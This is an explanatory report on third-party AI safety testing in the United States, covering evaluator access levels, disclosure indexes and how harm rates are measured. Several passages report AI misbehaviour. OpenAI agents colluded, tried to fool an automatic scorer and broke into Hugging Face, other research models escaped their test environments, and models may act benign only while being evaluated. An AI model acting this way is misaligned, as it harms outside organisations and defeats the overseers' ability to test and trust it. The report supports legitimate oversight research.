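# Third-party AI safety testing in the United States and what outsiders can verify

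## What outside testing is and who does it

In third-party AI safety testing, people from outside an AI company examine its systems, looking for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour or lax safety practices. In the United States, these testers work at universities, nonprofit organisations, commercial firms and one government office. They can test any product that is open to the public, but they mostly depend on the company's consent for access to anything more, such as unreleased models, training records or user conversations.

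In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the commercial security-testing firm Irregular describes its work with OpenAI on the AI company's 2026 model. One typical finding, according to the firm, is that the model discovered a previously unknown flaw in a widely deployed open-source database system and wrote an attack that could run commands on the server. Because systems in use may still contain the flaw, Irregular names neither it nor the database, so readers cannot check the finding.

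### The terms

A developer, meaning a company that trains an AI model and controls access to it, normally tests the model itself before release, which is called first-party testing. In third-party testing, someone outside the developer tests the model, whether or not the developer asked for it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, notes that internal teams know their own systems deeply, and it regards outside testing as a complement to their work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for going further, because outsiders are right to distrust companies that assess themselves, given how self-assessment has gone in other industries.

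An evaluation is a structured test in which the tester gives the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyses the responses. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. An audit checks a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard, and it may cover the model, the company's security procedures or its decision to release a model. In September 2026, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that executives of six companies had signed a White House document with a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", although auditors and evaluators do different jobs. Brundage and colleagues reserve the word "auditing" for verification based on deep access to non-public information. They write that most third-party assessment today relies on public information and public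 products.

Not all outside work is scrutiny. An assessor may confirm what the developer did by rerunning the same tests with the same prompts and scoring, or by following the reasoning that led from the results to a release. An assessor may also study the same question with entirely different methods. The Frontier Model Forum lists another purpose, supplementation, in which the developer hires outsiders because it lacks, for example, a biologist or enough staff for a busy month. Supplementation can improve the developer's own assessment considerably, but it doesn't give readers an independent check on that assessment.

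### Four kinds of claim

The simplest claim a tester can make is that a model can do something harmful. One success is enough to prove it, provided that others can confirm the success and know what help the model had. Irregular's database finding is a claim about capability, and so is its wider result that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in the firm's main test of hacking real systems, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It is much harder to show that a model cannot do something, because the tester may have had too little time or skill, or the model may have held back. In *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a report from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, one commenter argued that auditors need resources to match those of a malicious actor who had stolen the model.

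A claim about what a model tends to do, its propensity, concerns behaviour that nobody asked for. A model that is able to hack a server may never do so unprompted. Here the evidence has to be many runs in varied and realistic settings, with a count of how often the behaviour appeared and some reason to think that the model did not take the setting for a test. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) shows how demanding this becomes for one behaviour, a model's attempts to subvert the mechanisms by which its developers align and control it. The developer, on Apollo's account, must be able to state with confidence:

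- that training did not reward subversion;
- that strong evaluations and red teaming suggest no propensity for it;
- that the model never attempted it while in use inside the company;
- that someone would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

An outsider who has only the finished model can help with the evaluations and red teaming. The evidence for the rest is mostly in training records, internal logs and the company's monitoring.

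The prevalence of harm among real users is the number of cases divided by the number of users or conversations. Suppose a researcher poses as a distressed teenager and gets dangerous advice from a chatbot in 30 of 100 attempts. The researcher then knows that the failure is possible and that its rate is 30 per cent for those hundred scripts, but not how many teenagers write such messages, how many get such a reply or how many act on it. To find out, the researcher would need a sample of real conversations, which the developer holds, and some evidence of what happened to people afterwards.

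Finally, a tester may claim that a developer follows or breaks its own safety rules. Prompting the model provides little evidence of this. If a company has promised to complete certain tests before release, the evidence is dated test records, the documents behind the release decision and the recollections of the staff who made it. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine training processes, governance records and the allocation of computing power, and interview employees.

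### Three routes in

The most common approach is to test a public product without asking the developer for permission. Testers call this black-box access because they can send inputs and read outputs but can't see the model's internal workings. NTIA noted that researchers can do this without special access, and that inputs and outputs may be enough to answer some questions, such as whether an application produces unlawfully discriminatory outcomes. Uninvited testers choose their own questions and publish when they like, but they can test a product only after its release, and the developer may claim that they broke its terms of service.

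Invited testing takes place by agreement with the developer, before or after release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the purpose as confirming, or adding evidence to, claims about a model's critical capabilities and safeguards. METR, a nonprofit, evaluated GPT-5 in this way in 2025, for example. Its *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an AI review of the model's reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to METR's "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, so part of the assurance came from the company being tested. Contracts for such work are usually written case by case. Brundage and colleagues observe that the public rarely sees their terms, although developers can substantially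 influence the testing's timing, scope and publication.

In embedded assessment, outside evaluators work within a developer and use some of its internal systems and information. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this approach. Outsiders have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release, but a model can do damage while only the company's staff are using it, and much of the risk depends on the procedures around the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but events support it. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during OpenAI's own testing. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced embedded arrangements that autumn, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look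 independent at all* (2026) describes the doubts about OpenAI's arrangement.

### Who does the testing

The field is small. One estimate, quoted by NPR, puts it at a few dozen organisations worldwide. University researchers test public products and study whether the tests are any good. Campaign groups try out chatbots much as a customer would, usually to press for a change in the product or the law. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) focuses on whether models could escape human control. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, which it defines as an AI's covert and strategic pursuit of goals its developers did not intend.

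Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory that evaluates models for safety risks. Its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group that has issued AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology and whether the safeguards against misuse work. EquiStamp, like Irregular, is a commercial evaluator. A client asked it for a harder version of a well-known cybersecurity test, and EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that building one responsibly would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. The government's tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that works by agreement with developers.

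### From the 2023 commitments to the summer of 2026

In July 2023, several leading AI companies made voluntary promises at the White House, including one to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws in their systems. More than a year later, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) judged the follow-through uneven. Some companies rewarded researchers for finding security flaws, but few strongly encouraged safety research or gave concrete protection to people who did it in good faith. Meanwhile, the government had begun testing models itself. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release.

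The Hugging Face break-in brought evaluators to wider attention. OpenAI had given thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, a hacking test in which some tasks had no solution. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages and began looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

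Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science* that August, Holz credited the companies for reporting these events but objected that nobody outside could discover, reproduce or verify them. That objection is slightly too strong for one case. According to Tech Policy Press, Hugging Face had already noticed the break-in and stopped it, and OpenAI took another five days to trace the attack to its own tests. But a victim sees only part of a break-in, and OpenAI held the agents' messages and reasoning.

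### The chain from access to reader

Five things have to go right before a member of the public can rely on an outside finding. The tester must have access to the right system, observe it accurately, draw an inference that the observations support, and be able to publish it. A reader then has to judge the result. Good work at one step does not make up for a failure at another.

Outside testers can lack the access they need, most visibly when they have too little time. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio received four and reduced the scope of its assessment; AEF-1 notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, says that METR, Apollo Research and CAISI all lack the time and access that rigorous testing requires. Britain's AI Security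 Institute could not properly test the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only the company's word for them.

Observation also has limits. A model may recognise that it is being tested and change how it behaves, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a model capable of both evaluation awareness and deception could appear benign to evaluators and act differently once in use. Sometimes there is also too much material to review. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long. They gave much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable".

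Accurate test results can still lead to a wrong conclusion. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) advises policymakers to ask what a test measured and whether that matches the claim. Its example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions whose results are often used to support inflated claims about general reasoning. Irregular's report is a good example of a conclusion limited to what was tested. GPT-6 Astra also broke into a common browser's JavaScript engine, which runs programs in web pages, but the firm had switched off the browser's sandbox, a protective barrier, for the test. Irregular points out that an attacker would need a second exploit to compromise an ordinary browser completely, which is not clear from the headline result alone.

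The developer's interests have the most influence at publication. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the Hugging Face report, apart from the high-level scope and terms of the engagement. It also limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private report to the company had over a hundred. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say so, the company removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admit that their wish not to deter developers from inviting investigators in future affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their substantive claims. Information may also be withheld for reasons other than protecting the developer. For example, Irregular kept back the details of its database flaw because attackers could use them.

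Readers can sometimes check results in mathematics themselves. An unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems with machine-checkable proofs, which, as Tech Policy Press notes, anyone can download and verify in minutes. Readers can't do this when the evidence is an unnamed software flaw or a redacted transcript, so they have to assess the tester instead. METR helps by disclosing that it takes no payment from AI companies, but that it uses their products for free and works with unreleased models, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. In its account, Irregular thanks OpenAI for its commitment to testing and does not state who paid for the work or on what conditions.

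## How much access testers get and what each level can show

Most outside testers have only black-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued against relying on it in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, and later work on access builds on their paper. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) summarise the objections in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the British defence think tank RUSI. Testers can try only a limited number of inputs, and they choose those inputs based on their assumptions. Testers who don't know the model's design may also misread what caused an answer. On this view, rigorous audits may need access to the model's internals and information about its training and safety filters.

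*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that testers need at least the weaker form of access, which lets them query a system. Querying produces concrete evidence about that particular system and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The two positions are compatible, since the minimum may not be enough, but they don't establish which questions require deeper access.

This section follows one example through every level of access. A tester wants to know whether a chatbot's safeguard against giving dangerous biological advice works. The safeguard has two layers. The developer has trained the model to refuse requests for such advice, and separate programs called classifiers screen the user's messages and the model's answers. Most of the technical points below come from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie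 and colleagues, 2026), which reviews what each form of access allows.

### The public product and the programming interface

With an ordinary account, the tester can ask for the advice in many different ways. If the chatbot gives it and a biologist confirms its accuracy, the safeguard has failed at least once. Refusals are much harder to interpret. The model may be unable to answer, it may have been trained to refuse, a classifier may have blocked the request, or the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer adds to each conversation) may forbid the subject. Message limits may also leave the tester with too few attempts for a reliable estimate.

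The programming interface, or API, lets the tester's own software send prompts in bulk, which matters when failures are rare. If one kind of prompt succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who tries it 100 times has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure (0.999 to the power of 100 is about 0.90). With 3,000 attempts that chance drops to 5 per cent, so 3,000 refusals in a row would be fair evidence that this kind of prompt succeeds less than once in 1,000 times. They would not be evidence about kinds of prompt the tester had not thought of, and no tester can try every kind.

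Some access arrangements also include log-probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A tester can add up the logarithms of these probabilities for the tokens in a dangerous answer to calculate how likely the model is to write exactly that answer, even if it never does so during the test. Log-probabilities also make estimates more precise for the same number of queries. However, the sum covers only one wording, and the same advice can be worded in many ways. Charnock and colleagues class log-probabilities as grey-box access, meaning a limited view of the model's workings.

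### Safeguards off, and the model's reasoning

Some developers give testers a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse, and let them switch the classifiers on and off. Testers can then distinguish what the model can do from what the safeguards prevent. For example, the helpful-only version might give accurate, dangerous answers to 80 of 100 prompts, while the ordinary model gives 20 such answers with its classifiers off and one with them on. In that case, refusal training cut the number of dangerous answers by 60, and the classifiers cut it by another 19. If the helpful-only version had answered none of the prompts, the public product's refusals would have been poor evidence that the safeguards worked, because the model might have been unable to give dangerous answers anyway.

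This is still black-box testing, and the figure of one in 100 depends on how inventive the prompts were.

Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users often see only a summary of it. The raw text can help a tester distinguish a refusal from a failure. In the biological example, it could show whether the model worked out the advice and then withheld it or made a basic mistake early on. METR used reasoning text in a similar way with GPT-5. But written reasoning does not necessarily match the computation that produced the answer. Developers have techniques for keeping the reasoning faithful to that computation, and a tester who does not know which ones the company used, or how well they worked, has less reason to trust the text.

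### Inside the model

Testers can learn more if the developer lets them fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on their own examples. If the model then stops refusing and gives dangerous advice, the tester learns that it already had the knowledge. Fine-tuning therefore gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do. The result matters most where customers can also fine-tune the model, as they could with OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service.

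Full white-box access adds the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) and its gradients (which measure how small internal changes would alter the output). Testers can change the activations directly, which may bring out behaviour that prompting did not. They can also build a probe, a small detector for signs of, say, dishonesty in the activations. For the biological safeguard, such methods might reveal that a model has relevant knowledge it appears to lack.

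None of this proves that an ordinary user could get the advice, because users of a closed model cannot access its activations. The evidence for white-box methods also comes largely from open models, whose weights (the numbers set during training) anyone can download. Outside evaluators had not tried these methods on closed models when Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026. It is reasonable to expect them to work there, but nobody had shown that they did.

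### Documents, logs and staff

The tester also needs information from outside the model. The developer could disclose how much hazardous biology got past its training data filter, how often the classifiers miss a dangerous request, and which weaknesses it already knows about. This would let the tester attack the weak points instead of guessing. Transcripts of the company's own red teaming would show whether its experts had already broken the safeguard. Usage logs might show whether a customer had done so, and staff could explain exceptions to the safeguard, such as employees who work with the classifiers off.

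A tester who relies on what a company discloses depends on the company to be complete and honest. The company can also disclose very little. For instance, METR received an attestation from OpenAI that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This is useful, but an evaluator who could read those results could judge whether the internal tests were any good. Even a tester with every document can only assess the current safeguard against known attacks.

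### The three Access Levels

Charnock and colleagues combined these possibilities in a taxonomy with three dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and time. They were responding to a gap in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers who sign the Code agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code does not specify what that means in practice. It mentions three standards that a developer's methods might meet, and the taxonomy assigns an Access Level (AL) to each.

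| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release; helpful-only version; raw reasoning; classifiers on or off | AL1 plus fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, and classifier responses | AL2 plus activations, gradients and full access to the classifiers |
| Information | System prompt; outline of training topics; assertions about internal tests; design and performance of safety filters | AL1 plus detailed test methods and the settings for tools and text generation | AL2 plus full internal test reports, breakdown of training data, filter thresholds and staff access rules |
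| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the Code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

The match with the Code is the paper's own interpretation. The paper warns that even "state of the art" methods may not be enough to comply with the Code, and that it draws only on what companies and evaluators had made public.

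AL1 gives testers more than its official description, "black-box model access and minimal information", suggests. The Code calls for evaluators to judge whether safety measures work, so AL1 includes the design and measured performance of the filters. That information would help considerably in testing the biological safeguard. AL2 would add the classifiers' responses to each prompt, so the tester could see how close a blocked request came to getting through. AL3 would add the threshold at which the classifiers block a request.

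AL1 does, however, give testers much more time than they commonly get. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, and SecureBio had a similarly short time with GPT-6 Astra. So many evaluators get less than 20 days that it is odd to call 20 days "best practice", in the sense of what developers generally accept. The 20-day figure comes from the text of the Code, and Charnock and colleagues knew of no leading company that had given evaluators longer.

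A developer that limits testers' model access, information or time can only partly make up for it by giving them more of the others. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave, is very hard to find by querying, even for a tester who has seen all the training data. Extensive documentation is of little use to a tester who has only five days to read it. But log-probabilities, for example, let a tester reach a statistically sound result from fewer samples, which partly offsets a short deadline.

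Hurel and colleagues use the same three labels but define them differently. They put raw reasoning and system prompts at AL2, whereas the January taxonomy puts both at AL1. A reader told only that an evaluator had "AL1 access" can't tell whether the evaluator saw the model's reasoning. Until people agree on what the labels mean, a test report needs to list exactly what access the evaluator had.

Access has improved since Casper and colleagues published their paper in 2024. Some evaluators now read models' raw reasoning and have more time for testing. OpenAI and Anthropic have given British and American government testers several versions of their classifiers, along with the classifiers' scores, design details and known weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for the leading companies. In the summer of 2026, Wijk and colleagues worked on OpenAI's premises,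 where they read the records of its agents. But these arrangements cover only a few chosen evaluators, and researchers with ordinary accounts still have roughly the access that Casper and colleagues described.

### What the public can find out about access

No one publishes a full record of who tested which model with what access. The nearest substitutes are surveys of what companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers scored each company independently, and the companies could then contest their scores. Seven companies had submitted reports about themselves, and the researchers compiled the other six reports, including Anthropic's, from public sources. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

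The average was about 40, down from 58 the year before. The drop overstates how much disclosure declined, because 55 of the indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and the team had deliberately made some stricter. Half as many companies submitted reports as in 2024, which also tends to lower scores. Some of the decline is real, however. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but it did not in 2025.

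Companies usually published test results, but Wan and colleagues report that they often gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. The study counted an evaluation as reproducible only if the company had released the code and prompts. Only some companies let third parties assess a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so outsiders can't rule out that a model did well because it had seen the answers.

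Products that act on a user's behalf have even less documentation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 widely used AI agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It relied on public documents and correspondence with developers and did no testing of its own. It found records of third-party testing for three agents (Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex) and no information about such testing for 23. Of the 240 safety entries (eight per agent), 135 were blank. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 made substantive comments.

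A blank means that the researchers found nothing public, so some of those agents may have had unannounced outside tests. HubSpot, which sells business software, disclosed that an outside firm had tried to break into its Breeze agents, but it did not publish the methods or results. Both indexes measure disclosure, which is only a rough guide to access, because a company could give testers extensive access without announcing it or publicize a test in which the tester saw very little.

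The three Access Levels concern dangerous capabilities, so a tester who studies everyday harms may need other kinds of access. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) maps what developers and third parties evaluate in that area and what they miss. Data on how people use a product matters more for this work than activations do, but Wan and colleagues found that usage and its effects are among the subjects companies are most secretive about.

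### The developers' case for limits

Developers have serious reasons to restrict access. Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the model without paying to develop it. More limited access can still reveal trade secrets. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out internal details of a commercial model, such as the size of its layers, and an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Criminals could also misuse a helpful-only model or a list of prompts that defeat a biological safeguard. Finally, outside testing takes up staff time, often just before a release, because employees have to set up the access, supervise it and answer questions.

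Hurel and colleagues tried to sort these dangers by the kind of access that creates them. They held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluation groups, cybersecurity and other fields. Google, which has its own models to protect, supported the project. The resulting matrix rates each kind of access as a low, medium or high risk for each kind of harm. It rates permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous overall, because someone could remove safety controls or plant a backdoor. Reading the internals carries a high risk of theft. Queries and test results are the safest overall, but queries still carry a medium risk of theft, since a competitor can train a copy on the model's answers.

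The ratings are expert judgements, which the report calls indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Few of the report's real cases involve evaluators. The closest is from February 2023, when Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full model soon appeared on a file-sharing network. That leak shows the risk of handing over a model's files, but evaluators seldom need them. They can work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work at the developer's offices.

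RUSI proposes controls against both theft and misuse. The controls against theft include secure enclaves, which are protected hardware environments where approved software can run on the weights, and "no-export environments", which data cannot leave. To limit misuse, the developer would vet testers and give more sensitive access only to those with the right clearance or a task that requires it. Access would last for a fixed period, after which passwords would expire automatically. In the biological example, a vetted specialist could use the helpful-only model in a monitored room for four weeks but could not take a copy.

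These measures address the fear of theft better than the complaint about staff time, because somebody has to build the room, screen visitors and review records of their activity. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison and common standards so that the two sides don't negotiate every test from scratch. They acknowledge that enclaves are inefficient for very large computations and require all parties to be online at once. Evaluators would share the burden, since RUSI makes most of the procedural and contractual controls a joint responsibility, and a small nonprofit may struggle to meet them.

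Secure rooms also make it harder for readers to check the results. If the specialist cannot take transcripts out of the building, other outsiders can check them only if the developer agrees to release them.

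## Why finding a failure does not show how often harm occurs

A tester with deeper access learns more about a model, but not about how people use it. Measuring how often a harm occurs requires usage records, which the developer holds.

Outside studies of harm to users usually report the share of researcher-chosen prompts on which a model failed. Even an accurate share can be a poor guide to how often the model fails among users, as two prominent tests of ChatGPT show.

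### Two tests of ChatGPT

*Fake Friend* (2025), a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, describes how researchers opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds: one depressed, one fixated on losing weight and one curious about alcohol and drugs. They wrote 20 prompts for each and recorded the conversations, in which 45 of the 60 prompts led to a harmful answer. For a larger test, they sent each prompt 20 times through the API and labelled the 1,200 answers by hand. They classed 638 of them, or 53 per cent, as harmful, meaning that the answer could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour.

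The 53 per cent figure applies to those 60 prompts. The Center based them on the known interests and behaviour of vulnerable teenagers, but it could not find out how many teenagers send such messages. The prompts also differ greatly in seriousness. They include a request for a month-long diet that falls to zero calories a day and a question about whether steroids make people taller. The API test did not use the teenage accounts, so in most cases the model's input did not indicate that a child was asking.

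The 1,200 answers also carry less information than 1,200 independent tests would, because repeating a prompt mostly gave the same result. All 638 harmful answers through the API came from 36 of the 60 prompts, which produced them in 89 per cent of 720 attempts, and the other 24 prompts never produced one. A different set of 60 prompts could have given a very different total.

OpenAI replied that it was still refining how the chatbot responds in sensitive situations, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS. The AP reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity but then supplied detailed, personalised plans. Regardless of the 53 per cent figure, the recorded failures show that an account registered to a 13-year-old could, with the model then in use, obtain a suicide plan and farewell letters in a little over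 an hour.

A stronger study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), examined the consumer health tool that OpenAI had launched that January. Clinicians wrote 60 vignettes, or short case descriptions, and three physicians used published guidelines to decide how urgently each patient needed care. The team then made 16 versions of each vignette, varying the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms. Of the 960 responses, those to emergencies made headlines. In 52 per cent of them, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department, an error doctors call under-triage.

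That percentage is 33 of 64 responses to only four vignettes about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33. When the team tried four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health made no such error in 128 responses. Pooling the two sets would lower the rate to 17 per cent (33 of 192) without any change in the product. The rate among patients depends on the emergencies they actually bring to it, so neither number measures that rate. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that, in another set of cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four of 50 high-risk respiratory patients, or 8 per cent.

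OpenAI objected that the test did not represent how people use ChatGPT, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). The company told Digital Health Insights that it had designed the tool for conversations in which users add context by answering follow-up questions. The study's prompts told the chatbot to answer with a single letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask for more information. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that a system that fails with clear, complete descriptions is unlikely to do better with the patchy ones patients give.

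Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the same four emergency vignettes to six leading models, but could not include ChatGPT Health itself because it was unavailable in their region. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged 17 per cent of the time. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50 per cent. When the models had to answer the rewritten cases with a letter, it was 21 per cent.

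The answer format matters a great deal, but in this experiment a more natural exchange made the models look worse. Much of the difference came from scoring. Every free-text answer that counted as a failure recommended care within 24 to 48 hours or sooner, and many told the patient to go to hospital under certain conditions, such as a high blood sugar reading. The scorers had to reduce that conditional advice to one letter. Testing OpenAI's objection would require letting the patient answer the chatbot's questions, which neither team did.

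The 52 per cent therefore cannot be used as an estimate of how often the product fails in use. Another finding by Ramaswamy and colleagues is better supported. ChatGPT Health was supposed to show a banner with a crisis line to people at risk of suicide. In a vignette about a 27-year-old who had thought about taking pills, the banner appeared in all 16 versions that gave only his symptoms and in none of the 16 that added normal laboratory results. The answer format was the same in both sets, so it can't explain the difference. In ten of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, the banner never appeared.

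### When outsiders have the total

Researchers had a much better denominator for Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, because it posted its images publicly on X. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and users then sent the chatbot large numbers of requests to undress women and children in photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times article, used an analytics company's data to count 4.4 million Grok images in nine days. The newspaper analysed 525,000 of them with AI models and checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41 per cent of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

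The Center for Countering Digital Hate drew a random sample of 20,000 images from an eleven-day period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of them (65 per cent) were sexualised images of adults or children, including 101 that appeared to show children. The Center scaled these counts up to about three million and about 23,000 respectively.

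This scaling is valid because the images were sampled randomly. It would not be valid for the teenage prompts, which were not a random sample. The sampling error on the 65 per cent figure is less than one percentage point. The estimate for children is based on far fewer images, so its range is wider, roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Both ranges assume the AI-assisted classification was correct.

Differences in definition affect these counts more than chance does. The Center counted people in underwear or swimwear, so its total could include a user's edit of his own beach photograph. The Times counted only women. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 Grok images from the week to 1 January and found people in minimal attire in 53 per cent. An AI model classified 2 per cent as showing someone aged 18 or younger. That is four times the Center's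 share for children, but it includes images that were not sexualised.

xAI did not respond to the newspaper's questions, while X declared zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity and restricted the feature. Even the lowest of the estimates puts the number of sexualised images well above a million. All of them cover only what Grok posted in public. Its app and website also made images in private, and outsiders have no total for those.

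### OpenAI's figure for suicidal planning

Conversations with ChatGPT are private too, so the public depends on OpenAI for any estimate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The post did not give the number of users, but The Decoder applied the percentage to roughly 800 million weekly users to get 1.2 million people a week.

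This figure measures distress among users, not harm by the chatbot. Some of the 1.2 million may have received good advice and called a helpline. Estimating the number of dangerous replies would also require knowing how often the model responded badly to these users. OpenAI published only the relative change, an estimated 65 per cent fall in undesired responses about self-harm and suicide. The rate could have fallen from 20 per cent to 7 per cent, or from 2 per cent to 0.7 per cent. If each of the 1.2 million users received one relevant reply a week, the first case would leave 84,000 bad replies a week and the second 8,400.

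OpenAI reported that its new model behaved as desired 91 per cent of the time in a test on more than 1,000 conversations, which it had deliberately chosen because they were difficult. It warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Error rates from an outsider's difficult prompts do not represent ordinary use either.

### Why the detector's error rates matter

No one can read the conversations of 800 million people, so a company has to use software to find the worrying ones. The software's sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other users that it does not flag.

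Suppose that 0.15 per cent of 800 million users actually show signs of suicidal planning, and that the detector flags 90 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of all other users. The detector's rates are hypothetical.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who show the signs | 1.08 million | 0.12 million | 1.2 million |
| Other users | 7.99 million | 790.81 million | 798.8 million |
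| All users | 9.07 million | 790.93 million | 800 million |

The detector wrongly flags only one in 100 of the users who don't show the signs, but there are so many of these users that false alarms outnumber correct flags by more than seven to one, and only 12 per cent of flagged users show the signs. A company that published the share of users flagged would report 1.13 per cent, more than seven times the true figure. OpenAI makes a similar point in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a rare disease.

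If the error rates are known, anyone can correct the raw figure:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Here the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent, so the calculation is (1.1335 − 1) ÷ (90 − 1), which gives back 0.15 per cent. But the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 0.9 per cent, the same number of flags would imply a true share of 0.26 per cent, or about 2.1 million people. If it were 1.1 per cent, the true share would be 0.04 per cent, or about 300,000 people.

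OpenAI published neither error rate for its own detector and did not say whether 0.15 per cent is the raw share of users flagged or a corrected estimate. If it is a raw share, the specificity must be far better than 99 per cent, or the detector would have flagged at least 1 per cent of users. Even so, with a specificity of 99.9 per cent and a sensitivity of 90 per cent, a raw 0.15 per cent would mean a true share of about 0.06 per cent, or 445,000 people. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved, but outsiders cannot tell in which direction.

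To publish error rates, the company would also have to measure them. Clinicians can find false alarms by reviewing flagged conversations. To find missed cases, they have to search among users the detector did not flag, and in the example above only about one in 6,600 of those users is a missed case. The company would therefore need a large random sample of unflagged users, and would have to report how the clinicians defined a case and how often they disagreed.

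### What a clean test can rule out

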